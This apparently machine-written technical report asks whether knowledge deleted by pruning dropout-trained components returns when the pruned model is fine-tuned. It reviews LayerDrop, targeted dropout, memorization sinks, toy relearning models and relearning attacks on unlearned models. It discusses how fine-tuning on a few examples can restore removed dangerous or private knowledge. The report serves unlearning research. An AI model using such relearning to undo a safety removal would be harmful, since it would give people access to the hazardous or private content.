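# Whether capabilities deleted by pruning dropout-trained components return under fine-tuning

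## Structured dropout, pruning and the return of a removed capability

Structured dropout switches off whole parts of a neural network during some training steps. The resulting network copes well with missing parts, so engineers can train one large network and then cut parts out to make it smaller and faster. More recently, researchers have used a variant of the method to steer what a network learns from certain documents into certain parts, so that deleting those parts deletes what the documents taught. In both cases, the network may lose a capability when parts are removed and regain it with further training.

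This matters because anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and if a handful of examples restores dangerous biological knowledge, they can still get that knowledge. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that training data also includes personal information and copyrighted text that the law may require a developer to remove. A model that has only stopped reciting such text may still contain it.

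### Components and masks

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss (the gradient), and moves each weight a small step that way. Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and a feed-forward block of many neurons, which works on each position separately. "Component" here means any part that can be removed as a unit: a neuron, a head, a layer, or a module added to the network on purpose.

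Components that sit side by side in a layer add up their contributions, so the layer's output is

output = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the contribution of component i, and mᵢ is a switch, either 1 or 0. The list of all the switches is the mask. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put switches of this kind on attention heads in order to turn heads off one at a time. (For whole layers the formula is looser, because each layer works on what the layers before it produced, and switching one off changes x for all the later ones.)

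Setting mᵢ to 0 stops component i from affecting the output. It also stops the component from learning on that example, because the gradient for its weights contains mᵢ as a factor and is therefore zero.

Ordinary dropout masks individual neurons. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) dropped each hidden neuron with probability 0.5 on every training case, so that no neuron could depend on another being present. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a layer of five neurons. When the second and fifth are dropped, they don't affect the output for that training example, and their gradients are zero. A new random selection is made for the next example. After training, all the neurons are active, and their weights are scaled down to keep the average signal the same. Dropout was meant to prevent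 overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of the training data.

Structured dropout acts on larger units, such as attention heads, layers or fixed groups of neurons, and switches each one on or off as a whole.

### Random masks and data-tied masks

What a mask does to the inside of a network depends on what sets the switches.

Random structured dropout chooses which components to turn off without regard to the training example. Take a layer with four heads, each on with probability one half, and suppose that head 2 alone initially handles French verbs. On half of the French sentences head 2 is off, the loss is high, and the gradient pushes whichever heads are on to learn part of the task. If k heads could each do the task alone, the chance that all of them are off would be (1/2)ᵏ, which is a half for one head and a sixteenth for four. Training therefore rewards spreading the function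 across heads. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, dropped groups of weights for this purpose, "to induce group redundancy", before cutting layers out.

Dropout training probably produces overlapping, partial versions of a function rather than four identical copies. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) called copying each neuron many times "a poor solution" for making a network robust, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor code for a noisy line. They expected neurons in a layer to go on doing different things. This report uses "residual redundancy" to mean any full or partial copies left in the components that survive pruning.

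In data-tied dropout, the example or its source determines which components are on. Suppose a layer has six neurons. Neurons 1 to 4 are always on, neuron 5 is on only for a certain medical report, and neuron 6 is on only for a certain cookbook. The report gives a patient's blood type, which appears nowhere else. Each time the model trains on the report, neurons 1 to 5 all receive a gradient towards the blood type. Thousands of updates from other documents then partly undo the change in neurons 1 to 4, while neuron 5 is off and keeps it. Neuron 5 soon supplies the blood type whenever the report appears, so the loss on the report is low and the other four receive little further gradient towards that fact. The always-on neurons do learn English grammar, because every document reinforces it in them.

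Neurons like 5 and 6 are sink neurons. They are on only for certain examples or sources, so they store what is specific to those. The above account of learning and interference comes from *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), and an earlier image experiment gives it some support. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them, and tied a few neurons to each image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, switching those neurons off cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, so the separation was good but imperfect. A network with standard dropout fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels and had no known set of neurons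 to remove.

Giving each source its own neuron is impractical when there are millions of sources. In the 2026 work, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles with 500 always-on neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, of which each article switched on 100. A pseudo-random generator seeded with the article's identity picked the 100, so an article always got the same ones. Each sink neuron is therefore active for about one article in eighty, or some 75,000 articles, and only the combination of sinks is specific to an article.

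Random masks should spread a function across the network because they penalise any function concentrated in one place, while data-tied masks should concentrate it in sinks that other data cannot overwrite. Pruning should therefore leave much of the function in a network trained with random masks, but little in one trained with data-tied masks, provided it removes the right sinks. This isn't guaranteed, because the always-on neurons are also trained on the forget data and can store some of it.

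Some dropout masks are random but influenced by the input. *Revisiting Structured Dropout* (Zhao, Dada and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the chance of dropping a block of a feature map depends on how strongly that block responds. No example has its own fixed set of neurons, though, so there is no obvious reason for anything specific to an example to concentrate in particular neurons. For this report's purposes, such masks behave like random ones.

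Gradient masking resembles data-tied dropout. It zeroes part of the gradient so that some data can't update some weights, but it leaves every component on while the network computes its output, so every mᵢ stays at 1. Because the component meant for deletion is always on during training, the rest of the network can come to depend on it. Ghosal and colleagues found that deleting the designated neurons from such a network hurt its general performance, and that the harm grew as training went on.

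### Cutting a component and training again

Pruning permanently sets a component's weights to zero, while disabling leaves the weights in the model but doesn't use them. Both produce the same output, which is why papers sometimes treat them as one, but anyone who has the model file can switch a disabled component back on without any training. The experiments on the Wikipedia model used disabling. To forget an article, the model was run with the sinks of the most similar other article instead. Permanently zeroing the article's sinks was also possible and would have affected other articles only slightly, since removing 100 of the 8,000 neurons removes on average 1.25 of the 100 that any other article uses.

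Fine-tuning usually cannot restore a pruned component. A neuron's contribution is v·f(u·x), where u holds its incoming weights, v its outgoing weights, and f is one of the usual activation functions with f(0) = 0. The gradient for v is proportional to f(u·x), and the gradient for u is proportional to v. If u and v are both zero and no constant term is added to the input, both gradients are zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights at zero. If the capability returns, it must therefore come from the surviving components, and how much they have to learn depends on what they already contain.

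Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a small dataset. The forget set is the data whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should still perform well. In the usual formal set-up, as given in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), the retain set is all the training data minus the forget set, and the ideal result is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

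In nearly all of this research, a capability means the model's loss or accuracy on the forget set, or on questions about it, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. A model could fail to continue a sentence from a novel and still answer questions about the plot, so a careful experiment uses more than one measure.

Most work on making models forget leaves training unchanged and alters the weights afterwards, for instance by raising the loss on the forget set, the data the model is meant to forget. This is called post-hoc unlearning. Researchers test it with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model on a small amount of data to restore what it lost. The fine-tuning data and the test should not overlap, because repeating the fine-tuning data is not evidence that the model retained anything from before. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the attacker has one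 portion of the forget set and tries to recover a separate portion.

### Three outcomes of a cut

In the mildest outcome, the capability survives pruning and still works without retraining, which an ordinary test can easily detect. It can survive because redundant components remain, or through self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one within the same forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is incomplete.

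In the other two outcomes, the cut model fails that test. In a fast return, the capability is gone after the cut, but fine-tuning restores it faster than it would teach it to a comparator, a model trained the same way but without the forget set. In fresh learning, the cut model needs at least as much fine-tuning as the comparator.

A comparator is needed because almost any network can learn almost any small body of text if trained on it for long enough. Evidence that something was left must therefore come from how quickly the capability returns, not from its return alone. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes one measure of this speed, the Anamnesis Index, which divides the time the unlearned model needs to get back within a set margin of the original accuracy by the time the comparator needs. A value far below 1 suggests that the data left something useful behind, and a value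 near 1 suggests that it did not. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, instead compared how far each model had recovered after 50 updates. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the comparator did.

A model learning a capability afresh can also be slower than the comparator. *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining made it substantially harder to teach later than filtering it out of the data did.

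A score of zero immediately after pruning does not show how quickly fine-tuning will restore the capability, so it cannot distinguish a fast return from fresh learning. For example, one component might recognise a drug's name and another might turn the recognised name into a dose. The model would get every dose wrong whether the second component or both were pruned, but fine-tuning would have to rebuild only the last step in the first case and both steps in the second. Accuracy also hides how close the model is to the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. A right answer with a probability of 30%, just behind a wrong one at 40%, scores the same as a right answer with almost no probability.

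Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied post-hoc unlearning, not pruning. They put a language model through 100 successive removal requests by training it on random labels, then fine-tuned it on the forget data. With a low learning rate (the size of each training step), accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0.1%, then returned to 80.8% after fine-tuning. With a higher learning rate, it fell to 0.0% and returned only to 4.3%. Accuracy after unlearning was near zero in both runs, so it could not have shown which one would recover.

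The 4.3% is not a success either, because retain-set accuracy also fell to zero in that run and recovered only to 2.8%, so the procedure had wrecked the model. In the other run, retain-set accuracy rose from 0.4% to 65.3%, against 65.5% originally, even though the model was fine-tuned on the forget set. That is hard to explain unless most of what the model had learned was still in its weights. But the experiment had no never-trained model for comparison, and its definition of reversible forgetting requires only that performance return to its original level. Many relearning results lack such a comparison because training a second large language model from scratch is expensive.

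If a network is trained with structured dropout, using random or data-tied masks, pruning some of its components may make performance collapse on the forget set while it holds up on the retain set. The question is whether fine-tuning then restores the capability faster than a never-trained comparator acquires it.

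## What theory predicts about copies and fast relearning

Random dropout should spread a function over several components. In a very small model, one can calculate how much it spreads the function and how many training steps the remaining components need to relearn it after pruning.

### Dropout as a penalty on concentration

A simple model has no hidden layer and outputs a weighted sum of four inputs. The inputs are always equal to 1, and the target output is also 1. The inputs represent four components that compute the same thing, and the weight wᵢ represents how much the rest of the network relies on component i.

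During training, dropout keeps each input with probability q and multiplies the kept ones by 1/q. (This is called inverted scaling. Srivastava and colleagues note that it is equivalent to scaling the weights down after training.) The output is now random. Its mean is Σwᵢ, and input i adds wᵢ²(1 − q)/q to its variance. Expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so

expected loss = (1 − Σᵢ wᵢ)² + ((1 − q)/q) Σᵢ wᵢ²

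The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that dropout adds, which depends on how the weight is distributed. A total weight of 1 on a single input gives a sum of squares of 1, while the same total split equally among four inputs gives 0.25. Srivastava and colleagues derived this penalty for linear regression, where it also grows with the size of each input. They noted that it is a form of ridge regression, a much older method that penalises squared weights.

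For any fixed total, equal weights make the sum of squares smallest. Setting all n weights to w and minimising the expected loss gives

w = 1/(n + (1 − q)/q)

With n = 4 and q = 0.5, each weight is 0.2 and the full model outputs 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target because the penalty shrinks the weights. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) fit the target perfectly when every input is present, but under dropout they output 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an expected loss of 1, compared with 0.2 for the equal weights.

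We now prune the first input and retrain the weights on the other three without dropout, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Each step raises every surviving weight by a tenth of the gap between output and target, so the three together reduce the gap to 0.7 times its previous size. The dropout-trained model's output starts at 0.6, and over four steps its gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28, 0.20, 0.14 and just under 0.10.

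| Weights before pruning | Output after pruning the first input | Steps until the gap is below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with dropout: 0.2 each | 0.6 | 4 |
| Trained without dropout, concentrated: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 7 |
| Trained without dropout, spread: 0.25 each | 0.75 | 3 |
| Never trained: 0 each | 0 | 7 |

The concentrated model relearns exactly as slowly as the never-trained one, because its survivors never learned anything. The dropout-trained model has a fast return.

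In the third row, the network is trained without dropout, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero raises all four equally, and each ends at 0.25. Ordinary training therefore allows concentration but doesn't cause it, and in this example it can leave more behind after pruning than dropout does. An experiment on dropout needs an ordinary network as a control, because that network may also contain copies.

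Relearning speed also depends on how many inputs are pruned. If pruning removes three of the four dropout-trained inputs, the remaining one outputs 0.2 and closes only a tenth of the gap per step. It needs 20 steps, compared with 22 for a single input that starts from zero, so it has almost no head start.

### From identical inputs to networks

The same algebra applies to whole components. If a layer's output is a sum of contributions Eᵢ(x), the loss is squared error on that sum, and dropout switches each component on or off independently, the penalty is (1 − q)/q times the sum of the squared sizes of the contributions. For the same total output, this penalty is smaller when many components each contribute a little than when one contributes everything, whether the components are neurons or attention heads.

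A real network also has to learn what each component computes. In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) analysed a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whose hidden units were dropped at random. The dropout penalty for this network is (1 − q)/q times the sum, over hidden units, of the squared length of each unit's incoming weights times the squared length of its outgoing weights. They proved that at the best solution the product of the two lengths is the same for every hidden unit, so no unit matters more than any other.

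Units can be equally important without being copies of each other, though. Suppose two hidden units must pass on two unrelated signals of equal size. If each unit carries one signal, both are equally important, so the theorem allows a solution with no copies, and pruning one unit removes its signal entirely. If four units have only one signal to pass on, all four must carry it, as in the example above. The amount of redundancy dropout produces should therefore depend on how many spare components the network has.

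*Implicit regularization of dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) found something closer to real copies in nonlinear networks. In an effect the paper calls condensation, the incoming weights of many hidden neurons come to point in the same few directions. Two ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) compute the same feature, up to a scale factor, if their incoming weights and bias point the same way. The experiments used networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, initialized so that ordinary training leaves the weights close to their random starting values. When these networks were trained with dropout, the weights still condensed.

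Their theory covers dropout only on the last hidden layer, and the penalty they derive is again a sum of squared contributions. To check it, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, some with dropout and some with the penalty added directly to the loss. Both kinds reached a test accuracy above 88%, compared with 79% for networks trained with neither. The penalty seems to account for most of dropout's effect in this experiment.

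These copies fit badly with Srivastava and colleagues' expectation that neurons in a layer would keep doing different things. Their evidence came from a network of 256 hidden neurons trained to reproduce images of digits. Individual neurons did not seem to detect anything meaningful without dropout, but with it they detected edges, strokes and spots, and only a few responded strongly to any one image. The two experiments may differ because 1,000 neurons fitting a small dataset have far more room for duplicates, but neither tested this.

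Rare facts are a harder case, and they matter most here, because a forget set is usually a small part of the training data. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for models that predict a probability, such as logistic regression, which predicts yes or no. For the weight wⱼ on feature j, it is approximately

½ · ((1 − q)/q) · wⱼ² · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ²

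where i runs over the training examples, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of a yes. An example in which the feature is absent adds nothing. Nor does an example that the model predicts with near certainty, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then close to zero. Dropout therefore lets a rare but informative feature have a large weight. In a simulation with 50 rare useful features and 1,000 useless ones, dropout reached 73% accuracy on the examples where a useful feature was present, and an ordinary penalty on squared weights reached 66%.

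Dropout favours spreading even a memorised fact, which is rare and confidently predicted, across several components. Taken literally, the formula implies almost no penalty for storing such a fact in one component, but Wager and colleagues report that the approximation tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions. The four-input example shows why, if its target is changed to a yes. When one input carries all the weight and dropout removes it, the model predicts even odds, which gives a loss of ln 2. With q = 0.5 that happens half the time, so the expected loss stays above 0.34 however large the weight is. When four inputs each have a large weight, the model predicts even odds only if all four are dropped, and the expected loss falls to about 0.04. However, a rare fact contributes little to the total loss, so the pressure to spread it is weak, as is the pressure to learn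 it in the first place.

None of this has been proved for deep networks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports several ways dropout in deep networks behaves differently from standard penalties. It contrasts these networks with the models of Wager and colleagues, where the penalty is never negative and does not depend on the correct answers.

### Zero output with half the work intact

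In the four-input model, the output after pruning shows exactly how much is left. Adding one more layer breaks that link, as in the earlier example of the drug's name and its dose. Let

f = a · b · x

with x = 1 and a target of 1. Here b is the strength with which the network detects a feature, and a is the strength with which it turns the feature into an answer. At each training step, with the same loss and learning rate as before, a rises by 0.1(1 − ab)b and b rises by 0.1(1 − ab)a.

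Suppose pruning has removed the read-out but left the feature intact, so a = 0 and b = 1. The output starts at 0, reaches 0.1 after one step, and passes 0.9 at step 15. Now suppose the network has learned neither part and starts from a = b = 0.01. The output is 0.0001, which any accuracy test would also score as zero, but it passes 0.9 only at step 59. It takes 37 steps to reach 0.1 because each weight grows in proportion to the other and both start tiny.

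So two models with practically the same output can differ by a factor of four in how fast they relearn. The feature can speed up relearning without being a copy of the lost capability, as long as it is the part that is slow to learn.

The fast return is evidence of incomplete deletion only if b came from the forget set alone. If the retain set also teaches the feature, a model never trained on the forget set has it too, starts from about a = 0 and b = 1, and also needs about 15 steps. For example, a model from which one patient's blood type has been deleted can still describe what blood types are, and so can a model never trained on that patient's record.

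The toy models show only that the two mechanisms are possible. Their step counts depend on the learning rate and the starting values, and they leave out the many paths through many layers that a language model has.

### Relearning after damage in older networks

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists studied relearning in damaged networks as a model of human memory and brain injury. They found that retraining a network on some of what it had lost could bring back the rest. Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) described the effect in Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, and Hinton and Plaut analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987).

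Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to map 100 random ten-digit binary inputs to random ten-digit binary outputs. It learned all the pairs after 1,300 passes through the data. They then trained it on five new random pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 improved very nearly as much in the early stages as the retrained ones. This held even when they retrained it on only ten pairs and measured the other 90.

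The pairs were random, so the network could not learn a rule from some and apply it to others. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each association is spread over many connections, which it shares with other associations. Retraining on some pairs pushes the shared weights back towards their old values, which also improves recall of the other pairs.

For example, suppose a model has three weights, and its output is w₁ + w₂ for item A and w₂ + w₃ for item B. If damage lowers every weight by 0.2, both outputs are 0.4 too low. Retraining on A alone raises w₁ and w₂ by 0.2 each, which repairs A. It also halves B's error, because both outputs depend on w₂.

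With other damage, retraining on A can make B worse. If w₁ falls by 0.4, w₃ rises by 0.4 and w₂ stays the same, then A is 0.4 too low and B is 0.4 too high. Retraining on A raises w₁ and w₂ by 0.2 each, which increases B's error to 0.6. For random damage, retraining on A reduces B's error on average, because any damage to the shared weight w₂ shifts both outputs in the same direction.

Hinton and Plaut calculated the average size of the effect for a network with no hidden neurons, random damage to the weights, and random inputs of zeros and ones. At the start of retraining, a step on one item improves a second item by a quarter as much as a step directly on the second item would. If 50 items are retrained, each item left out improves by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, and each retrained item improves by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units, a ratio of 0.94. With ten retrained items, the improvements are 2.5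 and 3.25 units, a ratio of 0.77.

The effect disappears when the inputs are orthogonal, because they then have no overlap for a shared correction to act on. Random inputs centred on zero are nearly orthogonal in a large network, so the transfer between any two of them is small, but a larger network can also hold more items, which makes up for this. The effect also fades as retraining continues. The analysis assumes damage in a random direction, whereas someone who prunes a network to remove a forget set chooses the damage.

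A network might also improve on items that were not retrained by generalising from the retrained ones, in which case a network that had never learned the other items would improve on them too. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) separates this generalisation from recovery, which depends on the original learning. In networks with hidden neurons, recovery occurred without any generalisation, and it was larger when the weights moved further back towards their original values. Networks without hidden neurons did not show recovery without generalisation, so the calculation above, which has no hidden neurons, may mix the two. Comparison with a never-trained network makes the same distinction, since that network can generalise but has nothing to recover.

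Pruned weights stay at zero and cannot move back, so the closest of the older experiments to pruning is one that removed connections outright. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, used a network that mapped the spelling of 40 short words to their meanings. One group of connections near the input processed the spelling, and a group of "clean-up" connections near the output corrected a rough first estimate of the meaning. Plaut removed either 30% of the connections near the input or 50% of the clean-up connections, choosing the amounts so that either cut left about 20% of the words correct. He then retrained the network on 20 of the words.

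After the cut to the clean-up connections, accuracy on the retrained words rose above 90% in fewer than 20 passes. Accuracy on the 20 words left out of retraining rose from 20% to 68%. After the cut near the input, the retrained words took more than 40 passes to reach 90%, and the other words did not improve. Both networks had scored the same just after the damage, so the difference in recovery came from the location of the cut.

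Plaut attributes this to how regular the damaged connections' task is. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so practice on some of them helps the others. Similar spellings don't imply similar meanings, so the connections near the input have to learn each word separately. This is partly an argument about generalisation, so without a never-trained network to compare against, it is hard to say how much of the rise to 68% was recovery. In a second simulation, retraining on words whose meanings were atypical of their category helped the other words more than retraining on typical words did. The choice of retraining examples can therefore change how much comes back, which matters if an attacker chooses them. Plaut (1996) expanded the work into a much longer article with the same title, aimed at a theory of how patients relearn after brain damage.

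### Predictions for the two kinds of dropout

For random dropout, the theory predicts that fine-tuning after a partial cut will restore the function faster than the comparator learns it. This advantage should shrink as the cut removes more of the copies. In the four-input model, relearning took 4 steps against the comparator's 7 after one deletion, and 20 against 22 after three. The advantage should also be smaller in networks with little spare capacity. The theory does not firmly predict that a dropout-trained network will relearn faster than an ordinary one after the same cut, because ordinary training can spread a function too.

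Fine-tuning the pruned model on part of the forget set should also restore facts from the rest of it, and the pruned model should gain more on those facts than the comparator does. This prediction corresponds to Hinton and Plaut's result, and relearning attacks on language models can test it with held-out facts. The effect should be strongest where the facts share components, and weak or absent where each fact has its own.

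Data-tied dropout should give a different result. If the sinks hold everything specific to a document, pruning them leaves the other neurons roughly as they would have been without that document, like the surviving neurons of the concentrated model in the table. Relearning should then take about as long as it does for the comparator, and performance on facts left out of the fine-tuning should improve only as much as the comparator's. Pruning has to remove all of the document's sinks. They are active together and the gradient trains them all at once, so any half of them would probably retain much of the content.

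This prediction can fail in two ways even when pruning removes every sink. First, the always-on neurons may have stored part of the document. The theorems in *Memorization Sinks* address this case in a simplified setting. Second, the sinks may hold only the last step (a in the two-layer example), while the always-on neurons keep a feature b that they learned from the forget set. A few steps of fine-tuning would then bring the answers back.

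## Cutting components from networks trained with random dropout

If random dropout spreads a function over many components, a network trained with it should keep working when some of them are removed. Engineers have often tested this, but mostly by measuring overall performance without retraining. Their experiments are good evidence of how much performance remains after pruning, but only weak evidence of how fast a lost capability would return under fine-tuning.

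### LayerDrop

Fan and colleagues trained transformers with LayerDrop, a form of structured dropout that randomly skips whole layers. Each layer has a 20% chance of being skipped at each training step. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so when a layer is skipped, its input passes unchanged to the next one. After training, they permanently removed every other layer and ran the shallower network.

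One of their language models had 16 layers and was trained on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text. At a drop rate of 0.2, an average training step uses about 13 layers. Only 0.7% of steps use eight or fewer, and one particular set of eight, such as every other layer, comes up about once in 2.3 million steps. The network was therefore almost never trained in the exact form that pruning left it in.

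Fan and colleagues measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The full LayerDrop model scored 18.3 on the test text, slightly better than the 18.7 of the same architecture trained without LayerDrop. When the LayerDrop model was cut to eight layers without retraining, it scored 20.78 on the validation text, which is a different sample. An ordinary transformer performed poorly after the same kind of cut, though they show this only in a graph. Pruned LayerDrop networks also beat networks trained at the smaller depth from the start.

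Searching for the best set of eight layers, or learning a separate drop rate for each layer, was only marginally better than removing every other layer. Removing consecutive layers did much more harm, especially when they made up the first or last half of the network. When random sets of eight were removed, losing the layers closest to the input or output hurt performance most. Apparently, a layer's neighbours can compensate for its removal, but only if some of them remain.

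"Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout" gives a rule for choosing the drop rate, p = 1 − r/N, where N is the number of layers and r is the number to keep. Keeping eight of 16 layers gives a rate of 0.5. The experiments all used 0.2, and the networks tolerated deeper cuts than the rule implies, although a higher drop rate during training helped when the cut was deep.

They also fine-tuned the eight-layer model after pruning, and its perplexity improved from 20.78 to 20.56, or about 1%. This small gain is weak evidence that what pruning removes stays removed, because they had chosen the cut to do as little damage as possible, which left little to recover, and eight layers may be unable to do much better. They also found the fine-tuning settings hard to optimise.

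In another experiment they pruned a 12-layer RoBERTa model and then fine-tuned it on each of several language tasks. On inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, the six-layer pruned version scored 82.9%, compared with 82.3% for a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. On recognising paraphrases it scored 85.3 against 82.5. With three layers, the pruned model was slightly ahead on inference (78.6 against 78.1) and behind on paraphrases (75.1 against 79.4). These scores were measured at the end of fine-tuning, so they don't show which model learned faster. The small models pretrained from scratch used the same text, so they can't serve as untrained baselines.

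### Moving a function out of the units to be pruned

LayerDrop treats all layers alike. In *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead chose a pruning rule in advance and applied dropout mainly to the units it would remove, which are those with the smallest weights. (In an image network, a unit is a feature map, the output of one learned filter applied across the whole image.) At each training step, they ranked the units in a layer by the size of their weights, marked the lowest fraction γ as candidates, and dropped each candidate with probability α. With both set to 0.5, a layer of 100 units has 50 candidates and drops about 25 of them at each step. The ranking can change during training, so a unit that becomes useful can leave the candidate group.

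The two-input version of the earlier linear model shows what this does. Suppose input 1 is always on and input 2 is a candidate, which dropout keeps with probability q. Only input 2 adds variance to the output, so

expected loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + ((1 − q)/q) w₂²

The loss is zero when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Random dropout on both inputs would have made the weights equal, while targeted dropout moves all the weight to the input that pruning will keep. Gomez and colleagues likewise argue that when two subnetworks can each produce the right answer, noise in the one with smaller weights only does harm, so training shrinks its contribution towards zero.

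Targeted dropout aims to preserve a network's capabilities when units are pruned. Training moves functions out of the units that will be deleted, so the remaining units still perform them. Data-tied dropout is instead meant to concentrate a function in the units to be deleted, so that pruning removes it. Both methods assume that the choice of mask can control where a function ends up, and targeted dropout is good evidence that it can.

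Gomez and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 and pruned increasing shares of its units without retraining. They set the random dropout rate so that it dropped as many units on average as targeted dropout did. Guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Units pruned | No dropout | Random dropout, rate 0.25 | Targeted dropout, γ = α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
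| 10% | 90.1% | 67.5% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 80.3% | 25.1% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 10.0% | 88.4% |
| 60% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 26.6% |

Targeted dropout protected the network until pruning went past the half it had marked for removal, and then accuracy collapsed. More surprisingly, the network trained with random dropout was less robust to pruning than one trained without dropout. One possible reason is that random dropout makes units more equally important, as in Mianjy and colleagues' theorem. Removing the units with the smallest weights first may do little damage in an ordinary network because those units do very little, but in a network trained with random dropout they may matter about as much as the rest.

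That can't be the whole explanation, since a network trained with a quarter of its units missing should tolerate losing a tenth. Gomez and colleagues also tested a version in which both dropout and pruning acted on single weights. Random dropout helped slightly in that version at 50% pruning (93.1% against 92.2%) but hurt at 70% (72.3% against 81.9%). So LayerDrop's success does not extend to every network trained with random dropout.

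The protection was also weaker on a harder task. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a deeper network trained with the same targeted dropout settings fell from 74.3% accuracy to 33.0% after losing 30% of its units. The CIFAR-10 network still had 91.3% accuracy after losing the same share. Gomez and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet using much more of the network's capacity, which fits the theoretical expectation that redundancy needs spare components.

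### How far the protection reaches

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that dropout should protect a network against losing units only up to the dropout rate used in training. A network can become robust to dropout by copying information into several units, but training doesn't encourage more copies than that rate requires.

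Researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others had to memorise randomly shuffled labels. The researchers then switched off units one by one in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. All the networks lost very little accuracy until the share of units switched off reached the dropout rate used in training. Soon after that point, accuracy fell in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels. The networks trained on true labels stayed much more accurate, and did about equally well at all three dropout rates.

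This difference matters for unlearning because a patient's blood type is more like a random label than like the shape of the digit 7. If dropout leaves only a few copies of such a fact, pruning a somewhat larger share of units than dropout removed in training could destroy every copy while general skills survive. For example, if a fact has three copies in different units, removing a random 30% of the units has a 2.7% chance of deleting all three, and removing 70% has a 34% chance. However, Morcos and colleagues did not retrain the damaged networks, so they could not tell whether a memorised label was gone or merely too weak to determine the output.

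Batch normalization, which keeps each unit's activity in a standard range during training, can also make networks more robust to cuts. In the same work, image networks trained with it were consistently more robust than those trained without it.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied the dropout rates in training and evaluation separately. They trained networks with two to five hidden layers on handwritten digits, and averaged results over 20 training runs and 100 random masks for each trained network. They mainly measured whether the loss on new images fell or rose as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 images.

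With a training dropout rate of 0.1, more data helped as long as the evaluation dropout rate stayed below about 0.6, and made the loss worse above that. With the evaluation rate fixed at 0.7, a training rate of about 0.25 was enough for more data to help again, but at training rates above about 0.7 the network could not learn. The networks thus tolerated evaluation rates well above their training rates, much like Morcos and colleagues' networks trained on true labels. However, the boundary only marks where extra data stops helping, so a network just inside it may already have lost a good deal of accuracy.

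A dropout mask applied during evaluation disables neurons for only one forward pass, so it doesn't erase anything the network has learned. Pan and colleagues nonetheless describe a well-trained network that fails under heavy evaluation dropout as having forgotten, and they call this regime "dementia".

### Self-repair with and without dropout

In these experiments, the surviving components may already have contributed to the capability before pruning. In language models, self-repair can also hide the damage.

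*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. The gap between the model's scores for the two names averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. The researchers then replaced the output of all three heads with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, which preserves information about the grammar but removes the name. The gap shrank by only 5%.

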